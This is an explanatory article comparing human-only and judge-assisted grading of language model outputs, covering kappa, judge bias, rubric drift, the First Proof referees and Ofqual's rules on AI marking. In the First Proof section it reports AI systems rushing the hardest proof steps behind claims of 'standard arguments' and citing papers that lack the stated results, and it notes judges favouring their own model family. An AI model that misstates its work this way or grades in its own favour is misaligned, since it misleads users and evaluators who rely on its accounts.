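# Human-only grading when no automated judge exists, and how it compares with judge-assisted evaluation

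## What human-only and judge-assisted grading are

Language models now write many things that a program cannot check, such as long answers to expert questions, translations, prose proofs and essays. Measuring the quality of these outputs requires a reader to grade them. In human-only grading, people do all the grading, while in judge-assisted grading they share it with an automated judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other models. The choice affects both what an evaluation costs and how much its result should be trusted.

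In this invented example, a company has a model's answers to 600 hard professional questions, and experts grade each answer pass or fail. They need 15 minutes per answer and charge $100 an hour, so each grade costs $25.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | Giving an output a score or category under stated criteria | An expert marks answer 212 "fail" |
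| Rubric | The written criteria by which a grader assigns a grade | "Fail any answer that recommends an illegal step" |
| Reference label | The human grade that counts as correct when someone tests or corrects a judge | Two experts split on answer 212, a third decides on "fail", and "fail" becomes the label |
| Automated judge | A language model with a prompt or training for grading outputs | A model receives the rubric and answer 212 and returns "pass" |
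| Human-only grading | People assign every grade and see no output of an automated judge | Experts grade all 600 answers and nobody runs a judge |
| Judge-assisted grading | People and an automated judge both contribute to the result | The judge grades all 600 and experts grade 150 of them |
| Judge-only grading | The automated judge assigns every grade and no person checks | The judge grades all 600 and the company publishes its pass rate |

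Grades can take forms other than pass or fail. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pointwise grading, which evaluates one output at a time, from pairwise grading, which picks the better of two outputs, and listwise grading, which ranks a whole set. These formats do not always give consistent results. A model judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4, then not prefer the first when comparing them directly.

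*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic model judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output under evaluation, C is the accompanying material (the rubric, perhaps a model answer or some graded examples) and ŷ is the verdict. If answer 212 recommends a drug dose and C does not contain the current prescribing information, the basic judge's verdict rests on what the model learned in training. Some newer judges can search for missing evidence or run code before giving a verdict, but they are still automated judges in the sense used here.

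Unit tests and other exact checks are not model judges. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which people and AI agents work together, uses a program to compute every result that can be read from the task's state, and a model judge only for natural-language outcomes and the quality of the interaction. To audit the judge, two reviewers independently label a sample using the judge's rubric, and a third settles their disagreements. Settling disagreements this way, or by discussion, is called adjudication and is a common way to produce reference labels.

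A model can also label text that people wrote, which is different from judging model outputs. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) calls this "LLM-as-annotator" and recommends that researchers state which of the two they are doing. The discussion here covers only the grading of model outputs.

Human-only grading requires that graders see nothing from an automated judge, because a judge's output can influence their grades. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed graders the judgment of OpenAI's GPT-4 when it differed from their own. Graders called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Such a change may correct a real mistake, but the new grade is no longer independent evidence about the judge. *NLG Evaluation*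 (2026), an overview of how researchers evaluate generated text, also warns that crowdworkers may use language models to do the grading for them, in which case the evaluation is not really human-only.

Judge-assisted grading takes three forms. People may see the judge's grade, or its reasons, before deciding on their own grade. People may write the criteria and have the judge apply them, which *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes as the typical arrangement for model evaluators. Or the judge may score everything while people grade a sample, as in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), where the target is the experts' ratings and the judge's ratings are cheap auxiliary data. If people write the criteria but check none of the grades, the result is judge-only grading, however good the criteria are.

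### How model judges became common

Human ratings were the standard for open-ended text, but they were slow and expensive, so researchers adopted automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an output's wording with that of a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues made it common to use a language model as the judge in 2023. They did not claim to have invented the method, and cite an earlier blog post of their own and several concurrent papers, but they named it "LLM-as-a-judge" and were the first to study it systematically. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) traced its spread through 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Under 1% used a model judge before 2023 and 46% did in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43%. Only 433 of the 3,334 papers used both, but those were 64% of the 679 that used a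 judge. Practice in industry looks similar. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed teams that had AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) in real use. Of the 31 who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check outputs, 52% used a judge and 39% did both. The sample is small, and the survey probably drew heavily on its authors' own networks.

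### Bias and random error

Every grader makes mistakes. What they do to the final figure depends on which way they fall.

Suppose that 540 of the 600 invented answers deserve a pass, a true rate of 90%. An expert wrongly fails 30 good answers and wrongly passes 30 bad ones. Her 60 mistakes cancel out, so she still reports the correct total of 540 passes. A judge that passes everything also makes 60 mistakes, so both graders are right on 90% of the answers. But the judge's mistakes are all in the same direction, and it reports a pass rate of 100%.

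Judge bias is the judge's average score for a system minus that system's true average score, which in this case is 10 percentage points. Random error is the part of a grader's error that varies from one answer to the next with no consistent direction. Averaging cancels much of the random error, and grading four times as many answers halves what is left but does not reduce bias.

Wrong passes and wrong fails don't always cancel out in the pass rate. Suppose a grader misgrades 10% of 540 good answers and 10% of 60 bad ones. She wrongly fails 54 and wrongly passes 6, so her pass rate is 82%, which is 8 points too low, although she favours neither grade. Even when the errors do cancel, the misgraded answers still have the wrong grades, which matters to anyone who needs the right grade on a particular answer.

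People have biases too. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares three ways of deciding whether a business agent completed its task, using independently reviewed human labels as the reference. For one agent, the judge alone was right in 75.6% of cases, human reviewers alone in 67.9%, and the two together in 82.1%. The paper also reports precision (the share of cases marked complete that were complete) and recall (the share of complete cases that were marked complete). Counts inferred from these figures fit a set of 78 cases, 26 of them complete, in which the judge marked 21 as complete, the human reviewers 37, and the two together 28. If those counts are right, the judge was too strict and the human reviewers were much too generous. The paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests, and with so few cases the ranking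 of the three could easily change.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Calculating bias requires the true grades, which are usually unknown, so evaluators measure agreement between grades instead. Inter-rater agreement is how often two graders give the same item the same grade, and intra-rater agreement is how often one grader gives an item the same grade when grading it again later.

The traditional measure is raw agreement, the number of matching grades divided by the total. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, a guide for medical researchers, points out that the difficulty depends on what graders have to tell apart. Whether a patient survived sepsis causes little trouble; how red the skin is around a wound causes a good deal. She also passes on an objection from the statistician Jacob Cohen, that graders who do not know the correct answer and merely guess will still agree some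 of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader gave the same number of passes and fails but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two experts both grade the same 100 of the invented answers. Each passes 90, and they agree on 86.

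| | Second expert: pass | Second expert: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: pass | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| First expert: fail | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

By chance, both experts would pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. Kappa is low despite the 86% agreement because the experts mostly failed different answers. Of the ten answers in the table that the first expert failed, the second failed only three, and chance alone would have produced one. If each expert had passed 50 answers and failed 50, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

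A judge that passes everything would agree with each expert on 90 of these answers, which is more than the experts agree with each other, but its kappa would be 0.

Reports that a judge agrees with people more often than people agree with each other therefore need a closer look. The best-known figures come from Zheng and colleagues, who had 58 graders, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to 80 two-turn questions, producing about 3,000 votes. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, and two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Guessing would have given 50% without ties and 33% with them, so GPT-4 did much better than chance. But its agreement with people ranged from 70% when the two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was plainly better, so the overall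 figure depends on which models the researchers compared.

*TimeSage-EV* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse time series, follows the better practice of reporting raw agreement and kappa together. On 300 outputs, a judge and a human annotator agreed on 94.5% of labels for coverage of the key points (kappa 0.882), 98.4% for faithfulness (0.917) and 76.0% for quality (0.665). The kappa for quality is three times that of the two invented experts, even though they agreed 86% of the time. The quality labels had four options, and the kappa formula implies that chance agreement was only about 28%. The paper calls the quality result "substantial", a term that a conventional scale applies to kappas from 0.61 to 0.80, though the scale's cut-offs are a matter of opinion. Only one person labelled each output, so these figures can't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first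 any better than the judge did.

### What "no automated judge exists" can mean

Evaluators who grade by hand often say that no automated judge exists for their task. They may mean any of three things, each with a different remedy.

They may mean that no exact check is possible. A compiler and a set of tests can settle whether code works, but Pan and colleagues found that most agents in real use have no such fast signal. Teams with agents for insurance work learn of errors only later, from financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. All 600 invented answers also lack an exact check. A model judge is still an option in such cases. Zheng and colleagues used one because they found it "extremely challenging" to write a rule-based program for open-ended answers.

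Or they may mean that nobody has shown a model judge to work on this task. Success on some other task is weak evidence that it will. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong alignment with experts in many settings, but reliability varied substantially with the task, the rubric and the choice of model. Reliability can also vary between criteria within one task. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues had people read, judges agreed moderately well with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. Only 254 of the 679 papers with a judge reported a comparison with human grades. When a judge is untested on a task, an evaluator can test it against reference labels.

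Finally, a working judge may exist that the evaluator isn't allowed to use. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose open models, which a company can run on its own machines, because regulations kept them from sharing sensitive data. They were choosing models for their agents, but the same regulations would apply to a judge, which has to read every output it grades. Running an open model in-house as the judge may satisfy the regulator, but the evaluator then has to test again because this is a different judge from the one that passed the test.

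## When an automated judge should not be introduced

An evaluator who has an automated judge and is allowed to use it may still be better off without it. A system trained on the judge's scores can also learn its errors. Seven conditions favor leaving the grading to people. Few of them are absolute, and the one that critics of model judges emphasize most also counts against human grading.

### Missing or unreliable reference labels

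The usual evidence for a judge is that its grades match human ones. Without reliable human grades, that comparison is impossible and the judge's accuracy is unknown.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that even when researchers compare an automated judge with human graders, the result can mean little. The paper draws on measurement theory, the part of social science that studies whether a score captures what it is supposed to. A new measure has "convergent validity" if it correlates with an established measure of the same thing. Early papers on model judges relied mainly on this kind of evidence, which is only as good as the established measure. For generated text, that measure is human ratings, which researchers have often collected with vague instructions and inconsistent or missing definitions of the criteria.

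Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, a collection of rated summaries that many papers use to test judges. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together, and their instructions defined it as the quality of the individual sentences. Three later papers asked a judge to assess fluency in different ways. One wrote its own definition and used a scale of 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. The third gave no definition and asked the judge either to pick the more fluent of two summaries or to give a score from 1 to 10. Given these differences, it is hard to know what a correlation between the judge's scores and the annotators' ratings would measure.

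High agreement with poor labels is evidence that the labels aren't mostly noise, but it can't rule out a bias that the judge and the experts share. If the experts in the invented example misgrade 20% of answers at random, a perfect judge would agree with them on about 80% of answers, and no judge could reliably do better, since nobody can predict random mistakes. If instead the experts are in a hurry and pass whatever reads well, a judge with the same weakness might agree with them 95% of the time, and both would report the same wrong pass rate.

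Human labels can be poor enough for this to matter. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two sets of ratings of the kind that companies use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs people rate highly. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. For nearly one prompt in five, the human label therefore depended on which annotators the researchers kept, though this does not show that the remaining annotators were right.

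Annotators can each rate consistently and still measure different things. If one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both would repeat their own ratings and pass a test of intra-rater agreement.

The strongest objection to these arguments is that they apply equally to human-only grading. Labels too poor to test a judge are also too poor to publish as the result. Banning judges would not help the two invented experts whose kappa was 0.22. They need a better rubric, or their employer needs different experts, before it is worth asking who should do the grading.

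Ghafouri and colleagues still expect human ratings to be trustworthy when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, have stable views, and answer a form that doesn't distort those views. Judging whether a proof has a gap comes much closer to meeting these conditions than judging whether a reply to a political question is "appropriate".

Sometimes good labels are possible but nobody has made them yet. Making them is the first stage of human grading. In a small run it may be the only stage, because once the experts have labelled enough answers to test a judge, few are left for it to grade.

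### Criteria that are still changing

Graders sometimes find out what a rubric means only by applying it. If their standard for passing changes after the first hundred answers, the judge's prompt is out of date, and so are the labels meant for testing the judge.

This happened in First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. The organisers did not grade the first batch of ten problems, in February 2026. Participants discussed the solutions in an online forum, and The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI estimated at least five of its own attempts were good. For the next ten problems, the organisers wanted a proper benchmark and put people in charge of all the grading.

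*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how human referees graded 39 solutions produced by four AI systems. The editors recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem, from names that the problems' authors had suggested. They replaced each AI system's name with that of an animal, such as Ocelot or Badger, and gave every solution to two or three referees. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They could ask each other to explain a piece of mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. Giving the most weight to correctness, they graded each solution as essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. An editorial board read the reports and settled on one grade for each solution.

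During the grading, some referees asked where one grade ended and the next began. The editors answered that a solution with a mathematical gap needs only minor revisions if the referee is confident that a specialist could repair it and that nobody would have to check the repair. They also told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible solution below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. These clarifications affected which solutions passed, because "minor revisions" was the lowest passing grade. An automated judge with only the original definitions in its prompt could have drawn the line between pass and fail somewhere else.

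It makes more sense to let people grade until the rubric stops changing, and to consider a judge then. When a rubric changes, a model can regrade all 600 invented answers at little cost, whereas experts would have to reread them at $25 each. But somebody still has to redo the reference labels under the new rubric before testing the judge against them.

### A judge no better than the system it grades

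An automated judge is unlikely to notice a mistake that it would make itself. Before Abouzaid and colleagues settled on their ten problems, the problems' authors tried them on several leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. None of the models solved any of the ten, so a judge built on one of them would have been grading proofs for problems it had failed to solve.

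Referees also repeatedly reported that the AI systems worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and rushed the hardest ones. Some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and some cited papers that did not contain the result. Three of the four systems were harnesses, programs that call public models many times, and these tried to check their citations. Many bad citations still got through, which is modest but direct evidence that models do not check this material reliably.

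In First Proof, an automated judge that graded by resemblance to a model answer would have been least reliable on the most interesting solutions. Checking a proof is often easier than finding one, which is an argument for automated judges, and every problem had a human proof of at most eight pages that a judge could have used as the model answer. This works well when correct solutions resemble each other, but the systems sometimes found arguments that differed from the human ones. One system solved a problem about equations with random noise by a new route that impressed the referees.

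A judge that is too weak to grade individual outputs can still be useful for rough comparisons between models. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models each write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Their judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than some of those it graded. Trained people rated 60 of the 3,560 interpretations. The judge's scores followed the broad differences between the five models but were often wrong on individual excerpts where the speaker's meaning was not literal. Han and colleagues conclude that such a judge is suitable for screening out poor models but not for replacing human raters.

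That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The human raters saw only 12 outputs per model, and the trend has only five data points, one for each model. The raters also scored accuracy, nuance and coherence, while the judge used different criteria, which may explain part of the mismatch.

An evaluator can use a weak judge more safely by having people grade a sample and using their grades to correct the judge's average. But if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, this can at best halve the number of human labels needed. It saves no labels when each proof needs its own verdict, as in First Proof.

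The referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems. For each of two others, they judged that at least one solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. The best system got six or seven problems basically right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

### Formal proof and the supply of referees

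Unlike work in most subjects, a mathematical proof can be checked for correctness without a human referee or an automated judge. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. This check is exact, like a unit test.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, since a proof assistant will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. They may also have to decide whether the theorem proves enough to solve the problem. One problem in First Proof is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality holds. First Proof's own argument establishes it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, although it may hold up to 1/3. Even if a formal proof settled the inequality for some range of p, a mathematician would still have to judge whether that range was wide enough to count as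 a solution. A proof assistant also can't check attribution. Several solutions to a problem about Möbius bands reused phrasing and labels from the problem author's earlier paper without citing it.

Proofs in ordinary prose still need referees, who are scarce. First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find 30 of them for 39 solutions. At the same ratio, 600 proofs would require about 460. The referees would also need the right specialties, because a specialist in von Neumann algebras can't replace one in tropical geometry.

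The same limit applies to the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. A proof assistant can check any that come with a formal proof, but someone who knows the field has to check those written only in prose.

Human grading is therefore not always a usable fallback. If there are too few specialists to grade every output, an evaluator can have them grade a random sample, or can publish the outputs and state plainly that nobody has checked them. Either is better than using less qualified graders, because a non-specialist would pass a proof that is flawless on the routine steps but vague on the hard one.

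### Judge and system from one model family

An automated judge may favour writing that resembles its own, and it may share knowledge gaps with related models. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues saw signs of favouritism but considered their data too limited to establish that the bias was real. GPT-4 as judge gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human graders did, and an early version of Claude gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference.

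This is usually the easiest of the seven conditions to avoid, because the evaluator can pick a judge from another company. Han and colleagues used an Anthropic model to grade models from Cohere, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. They chose it for its reported agreement with people, but it also came from a company with no models in the comparison. But when a test includes systems from every leading company, every strong judge is related to at least one of them. Companies also train their models on much of the same public text, so a judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the systems it grades.

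A judge's bias can distort a ranking if it varies between systems. Suppose a judge inflates the pass rate of a model from its own family by 10 percentage points and a rival's by 4. The comparison then shifts by 6 points in favor of the related model. If the judge inflated both by 10 points, the pass rates would be wrong but the difference between them would be right. An evaluator with human grades for each system can measure the difference in bias directly, so sharing a family with one of the systems is more a reason to test the judge further than to give up on judges.

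### Human reaction as the thing being measured

Some evaluations measure how people respond to an output, such as whether readers find an answer reassuring or which of two replies they prefer. In these cases, the graders' reactions are the result, not estimates of a separate correct grade, and an automated judge can only predict them.

RLHF is the largest practical case. Annotators compare outputs, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which output people prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such a model usually learns the majority's choice, and that its score does not show whether people were nearly unanimous or almost evenly split. For an evaluator who wants to know how readers react, a near-even split may be the most important finding.

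Using reward models in training is reasonable because no company can ask a panel of readers about every output, and predicting readers' reactions is often good enough. The case for using them in an evaluation is weaker, because the outputs may be of a new kind that provokes reactions nobody has recorded.

A more troubling reply is that there may be no human reaction to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 public opinion study in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and on several issues their answers barely correlated. Respondents who have no opinion often supply one to be cooperative. Others make up their minds on the spot, and choose differently when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate. A reader who prefers reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth reporting, but one whose ratings of a routine greeting vary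 wildly probably has no preference.

People should still do the grading in these cases, but the evaluator should show them some items twice, vary the wording and shuffle the order. If the ratings change too much, the evaluation has no result to report, whether the grader is a person or an automated judge.

### Rules that require a person to decide

A law, contract or professional code can rule out an automated judge before anyone tests one. In the clearest example, Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, told all exam boards and other awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. The rules concern students and do not bind a company grading a model's answers, but Ofqual's reasons would apply to many decisions about people.

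Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", so a model cannot be one. Ofqual (2024) adds that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make the marks unfair. It does not object to a program that applies a marking scheme fixed by human experts, which it does not class as AI. This distinction is close to the one between exact checks and model judges.

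Ofqual has since kept to this position. Its *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) describes AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It stresses that students can challenge a mark, which is difficult if the explanation for it is unreliable or missing. Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy on 16 July 2026, but its announcement, relayed in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, says the regulatory approach "remains the same".

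The rule forbids only marking by an automated judge alone, and Ofqual considers AI promising for checking human markers' work and training new markers. Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), an Indian newspaper's account of a Mail on Sunday story, reported in November 2026 that guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the exam boards, lets schools go further. Under this guidance, teachers can use chatbots such as ChatGPT to help mark coursework under human oversight. Will van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school, called this preposterous and said there was no evidence that a general chatbot could mark fairly. The Joint Council replied that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*.

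The word "primary" matters because when a teacher signs off a chatbot's mark without reading the coursework, AI is the sole marker in practice, even if not on paper.

The best objection to the rule comes from the e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. Human markers tire and their standards drift, which is why exam boards already rely on double marking and moderation. The association therefore thinks the decision to use AI should depend on whether it can make marking more accurate and fairer. It cites a project in which AI marks agreed with a moderated benchmark more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of responses, with doubtful cases referred to people.

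It is right to compare an automated judge with fallible human markers. But the association exists to promote technology in assessment, and it reports its figure without a kappa or the rate at which two human markers agreed. Even excellent agreement would not explain to a student why she received her mark. An exam board also has to follow the rule while it stands, however well a judge performs.

Anyone under a similar duty should check exactly what it forbids. A rule that a person must make the decision may still allow that person to see an automated judge's suggestion, but a promise to clients that no AI will read their files does not allow this.

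### Material that may not go to a model

Patient records and client files may be off limits to an automated judge for legal reasons. Test questions may be off limits because a model's provider could store them and later train on them, which would spoil the test. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore asked the people who wrote the problems not to discuss them with any AI system before the announcement, except under zero data retention, where the provider keeps no copy. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available on those terms, so they left it out of their early trials.

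Such an arrangement can solve the problem, as can running an open model in-house, though either may mean settling for a different judge. The restriction can also expire. First Proof had little need for secrecy after it ran its problems through the four competing systems at the end of May, and it published everything on 10 June. For test questions, the solution may therefore be to wait. Waiting doesn't help with patient records, which remain just as confidential after the evaluation.

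### The questions in order

An evaluator can work through the conditions as follows. The order puts first the questions that no test of a judge could overturn.

1. Can a program check exactly what the evaluation is meant to find out? If yes, use the program. Human-only grading is the wrong choice here, except for whatever the program cannot check.
2. Is the aim to learn how people react? If yes, ask people from the intended audience, and repeat some items to see whether their reactions are stable.
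3. Are there enough graders with the expertise to catch the errors that matter? If no, human-only grading is again the wrong choice, and labels from non-experts can't validate a judge either. Have the available experts grade a smaller random sample, or report the outputs as unchecked.
4. Does a rule or professional duty require a person to decide? If yes, a person decides, and the wording of the rule determines whether a judge may assist.
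5. May the material go to a model, on some terms or on the evaluator's own machines? If no, people do all the grading.
6. Has the rubric stopped changing? If no, people grade until it has.
7. Do qualified graders, working separately, agree well enough for the decision at hand? If no, repair the rubric or the labels before relying on either people or a judge.
8. Is there good reason to think that the judge can catch errors that the system itself would make? If no, keep to human-only grading for verdicts on individual outputs, and consider the judge at most for rough screening.
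9. Does the judge belong to the same model family as any system it will grade? If yes, find another judge or measure its bias separately for each system. If no, the judge is a reasonable candidate, and the evaluator can go on to test it against reference labels.

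## How to run human-only grading

An evaluator using only human graders has to choose the graders, draft a rubric on a pilot batch, train the graders, give them the answers without naming the systems that produced them, collect the grades, and then resolve and report disagreements. Cost and precision depend heavily on whether graders score answers or compare them, and on whether each answer gets one grade or two.

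### Choosing graders

A careful layperson can grade the tone of an answer about tax, but it takes a tax adviser to notice that the answer uses last year's threshold. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) needed graders for open-ended business questions of the kind a European executive might ask. They screened CVs, interviewed every candidate and chose 47 people, who each graded only their own field (finance, marketing, business or product).

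Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that Google's contractors rating Gemini's answers could at first skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, but that new guidance in December 2024 told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. That is a fair answer if the form records accuracy separately from format. If it asks for one overall score, a rating from someone who could judge only the layout counts as much as an expert's. It is safer to let graders pass an answer on to someone better qualified.

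Even experienced graders can apply very different standards. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared two groups who had marked errors in the same English-to-German translations, using a detailed protocol that both groups already knew. One group marked 0.53 errors per segment and the other 3.37, a difference the researchers attributed mainly to the annotators themselves. Yet the two groups agreed on which system was better in about 95% of pairs, so the choice of group affected the error count far more than the ranking. An evaluator can find out how strict candidates are before grading starts by giving them a short trial on answers with known errors.

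### Drafting the rubric and training graders

Having several people grade the same answers can reveal where a rubric is vague. Suppose the draft in the invented example includes the line "Fail any answer that would mislead a client", and three experts separately grade a pilot batch of 30 answers. One expert fails an answer that leaves out a filing deadline, and the other two pass it because everything in it is true. They disagree because the rubric doesn't say whether omissions count, so grading more carefully wouldn't help. The company has to decide whether omissions count, add the decision to the rubric, and test the new version on 30 fresh answers, since the experts have by now discussed the old ones.

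EuroExec has a real example of this problem. Its graders scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five broad qualities and also against a checklist of requirements specific to the question. One answer advised a German grocery chain on whether to expand into Italy. One grader gave it 5 for actionability and 4 for fit with local conditions, while the other gave it 2 and 1. On the checklist they nearly agreed, giving it 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. Across the study, the correlation between two graders' scores (1 is perfect, 0 is none) was 0.29 for the broad qualities and 0.52 for the checklist.

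Someone has to write a separate checklist for each question, and a good answer that the writer didn't foresee will lose marks. A compromise is to use one rubric for all questions but word each item as something a grader can point to in the text.

For training, all the graders grade the same set of about 20 answers, compare results and discuss the differences. They then grade a second set without discussion to check whether the training worked. Both sets should come from outside the 600. Any later clarification goes to every grader in writing, and if it changes what counts as a pass, someone has to regrade the earlier answers it affects.

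### Hiding the system and sharing out the answers

Graders who know which company's model wrote an answer may let their opinion of the company affect the grade. Arnal and colleagues removed the models' names and shuffled the answers to each question. Labels should also change from one question to the next, because a grader who has read a hundred answers labelled "Model B" will have formed an opinion of that model. Graders may still recognise a system by its style. GPT-5.5's answers in EuroExec were far longer than the others, so some graders may have learned to recognise them. An evaluator can ask graders at the end to guess which system wrote which answers, and report it if they do better than chance.

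Experts also differ in strictness, which can distort the results. Suppose the invented company compares two equally good models, and one expert would pass 50% of either model's answers while another would pass 70%. If the strict expert grades all of the first model's answers and the lenient one grades all of the second's, the second model will appear 20 points better. The company can avoid this by having the same expert grade both models' answers to a question, in random order.

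*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested this remedy on nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments by professional translators. Three people had rated every translation, so the researchers could use the ratings to simulate many smaller studies and check how often a second study confirmed the direction of every significant difference in the first. For English to German, giving all systems' translations of a document to the same grader roughly doubled the probability of such agreement compared with unrestricted assignment.

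Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, although their evidence is mixed. Equal workloads made the German rankings more stable, but the Chinese rankings were more stable when a few people did most of the grading. The case for equal workloads is stronger for a pass rate, because a grader who does most of the grading largely determines the result.

Another option is to subtract each grader's average from their scores and divide by the standard deviation. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly, because it helped most in studies that had not followed their other advice. It is useless for a pass rate because it gives every grader the same average.

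### Absolute scores or pairwise comparisons

Graders produce absolute scores by grading answers one at a time rather than in pairs. The hypothetical company needs absolute scores because it wants to know how many of its 600 answers are fit to send to a client. A pairwise comparison can produce a winner even when both answers are unfit. Comparisons would be enough if the company only wanted to choose between two models.

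The usual argument for comparisons is that people can make them more consistently than they can assign scores. A strict expert and a lenient one can agree that the first answer is better while disagreeing about whether either should pass. Kocmi and colleagues recount how WMT, the annual machine translation evaluation, has switched between the two methods. It began in 2006 with scores for accuracy and fluency, moved to comparisons in 2008 because they took less effort and graders agreed more, and returned to scores in 2017, this time on a scale from 0 to 100.

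EuroExec offers little support for the claim about agreement. Its graders both scored and ranked the answers to each question, and their rankings agreed no better than their scores. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.34 between two graders' direct rankings, 0.35 between the orders implied by their broad scores, and 0.43 between those implied by the checklist. However, the same people scored and ranked the same answers, so their scores probably influenced their rankings.

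How often a model wins also depends on which answers it is compared with. Against five other models, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best answer 49.5% of the time. On 33 questions where the graders also saw an answer by a human expert, this fell to 9.1%, while its average rubric score fell only from 4.14 to 4.04.

Comparisons save less work than they seem to. The grader still has to read both answers, and six systems produce 15 pairs per question, although ranking all six at once takes only six readings. For most evaluations, it is probably best to have one expert grade every system's answer to a question, then say which she prefers wherever two receive the same grade. Stating a preference takes little extra time once she has read both answers, and it can separate two models that pass nearly everything. Comparisons alone make sense when nobody can say what counts as good enough, as with two short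 stories.

### One grade per answer or two

Suppose an evaluator can afford B grades and gives each answer k of them, which covers B/k answers. Two things make the average uncertain. Answers differ in quality, which is the item variance, and graders differ over the same answer, which is the grader-error variance. Averaging k grades of one answer divides its error variance by k. The variance of the overall mean is then:

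(item variance + error variance / k) ÷ (B / k) = (k × item variance + error variance) / B

Increasing k raises the first term and doesn't change the second, so k = 1 gives the most precise average. Grading an old answer again gives information only about the graders, while grading a new answer also gives information about the system.

With pass/fail grades and a 60% pass rate, the total variance of a single grade is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If two experts disagree on 15% of answers, the error variance is half that rate, 0.075, which leaves an item variance of 0.165. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance of the mean.

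| Plan | Grades | Cost | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 answers, once each | 150 | $3,750 | ±7.8 points |
| 300 answers, twice each | 600 | $15,000 | ±5.1 points |
| 600 answers, once each | 600 | $15,000 | ±3.9 points |
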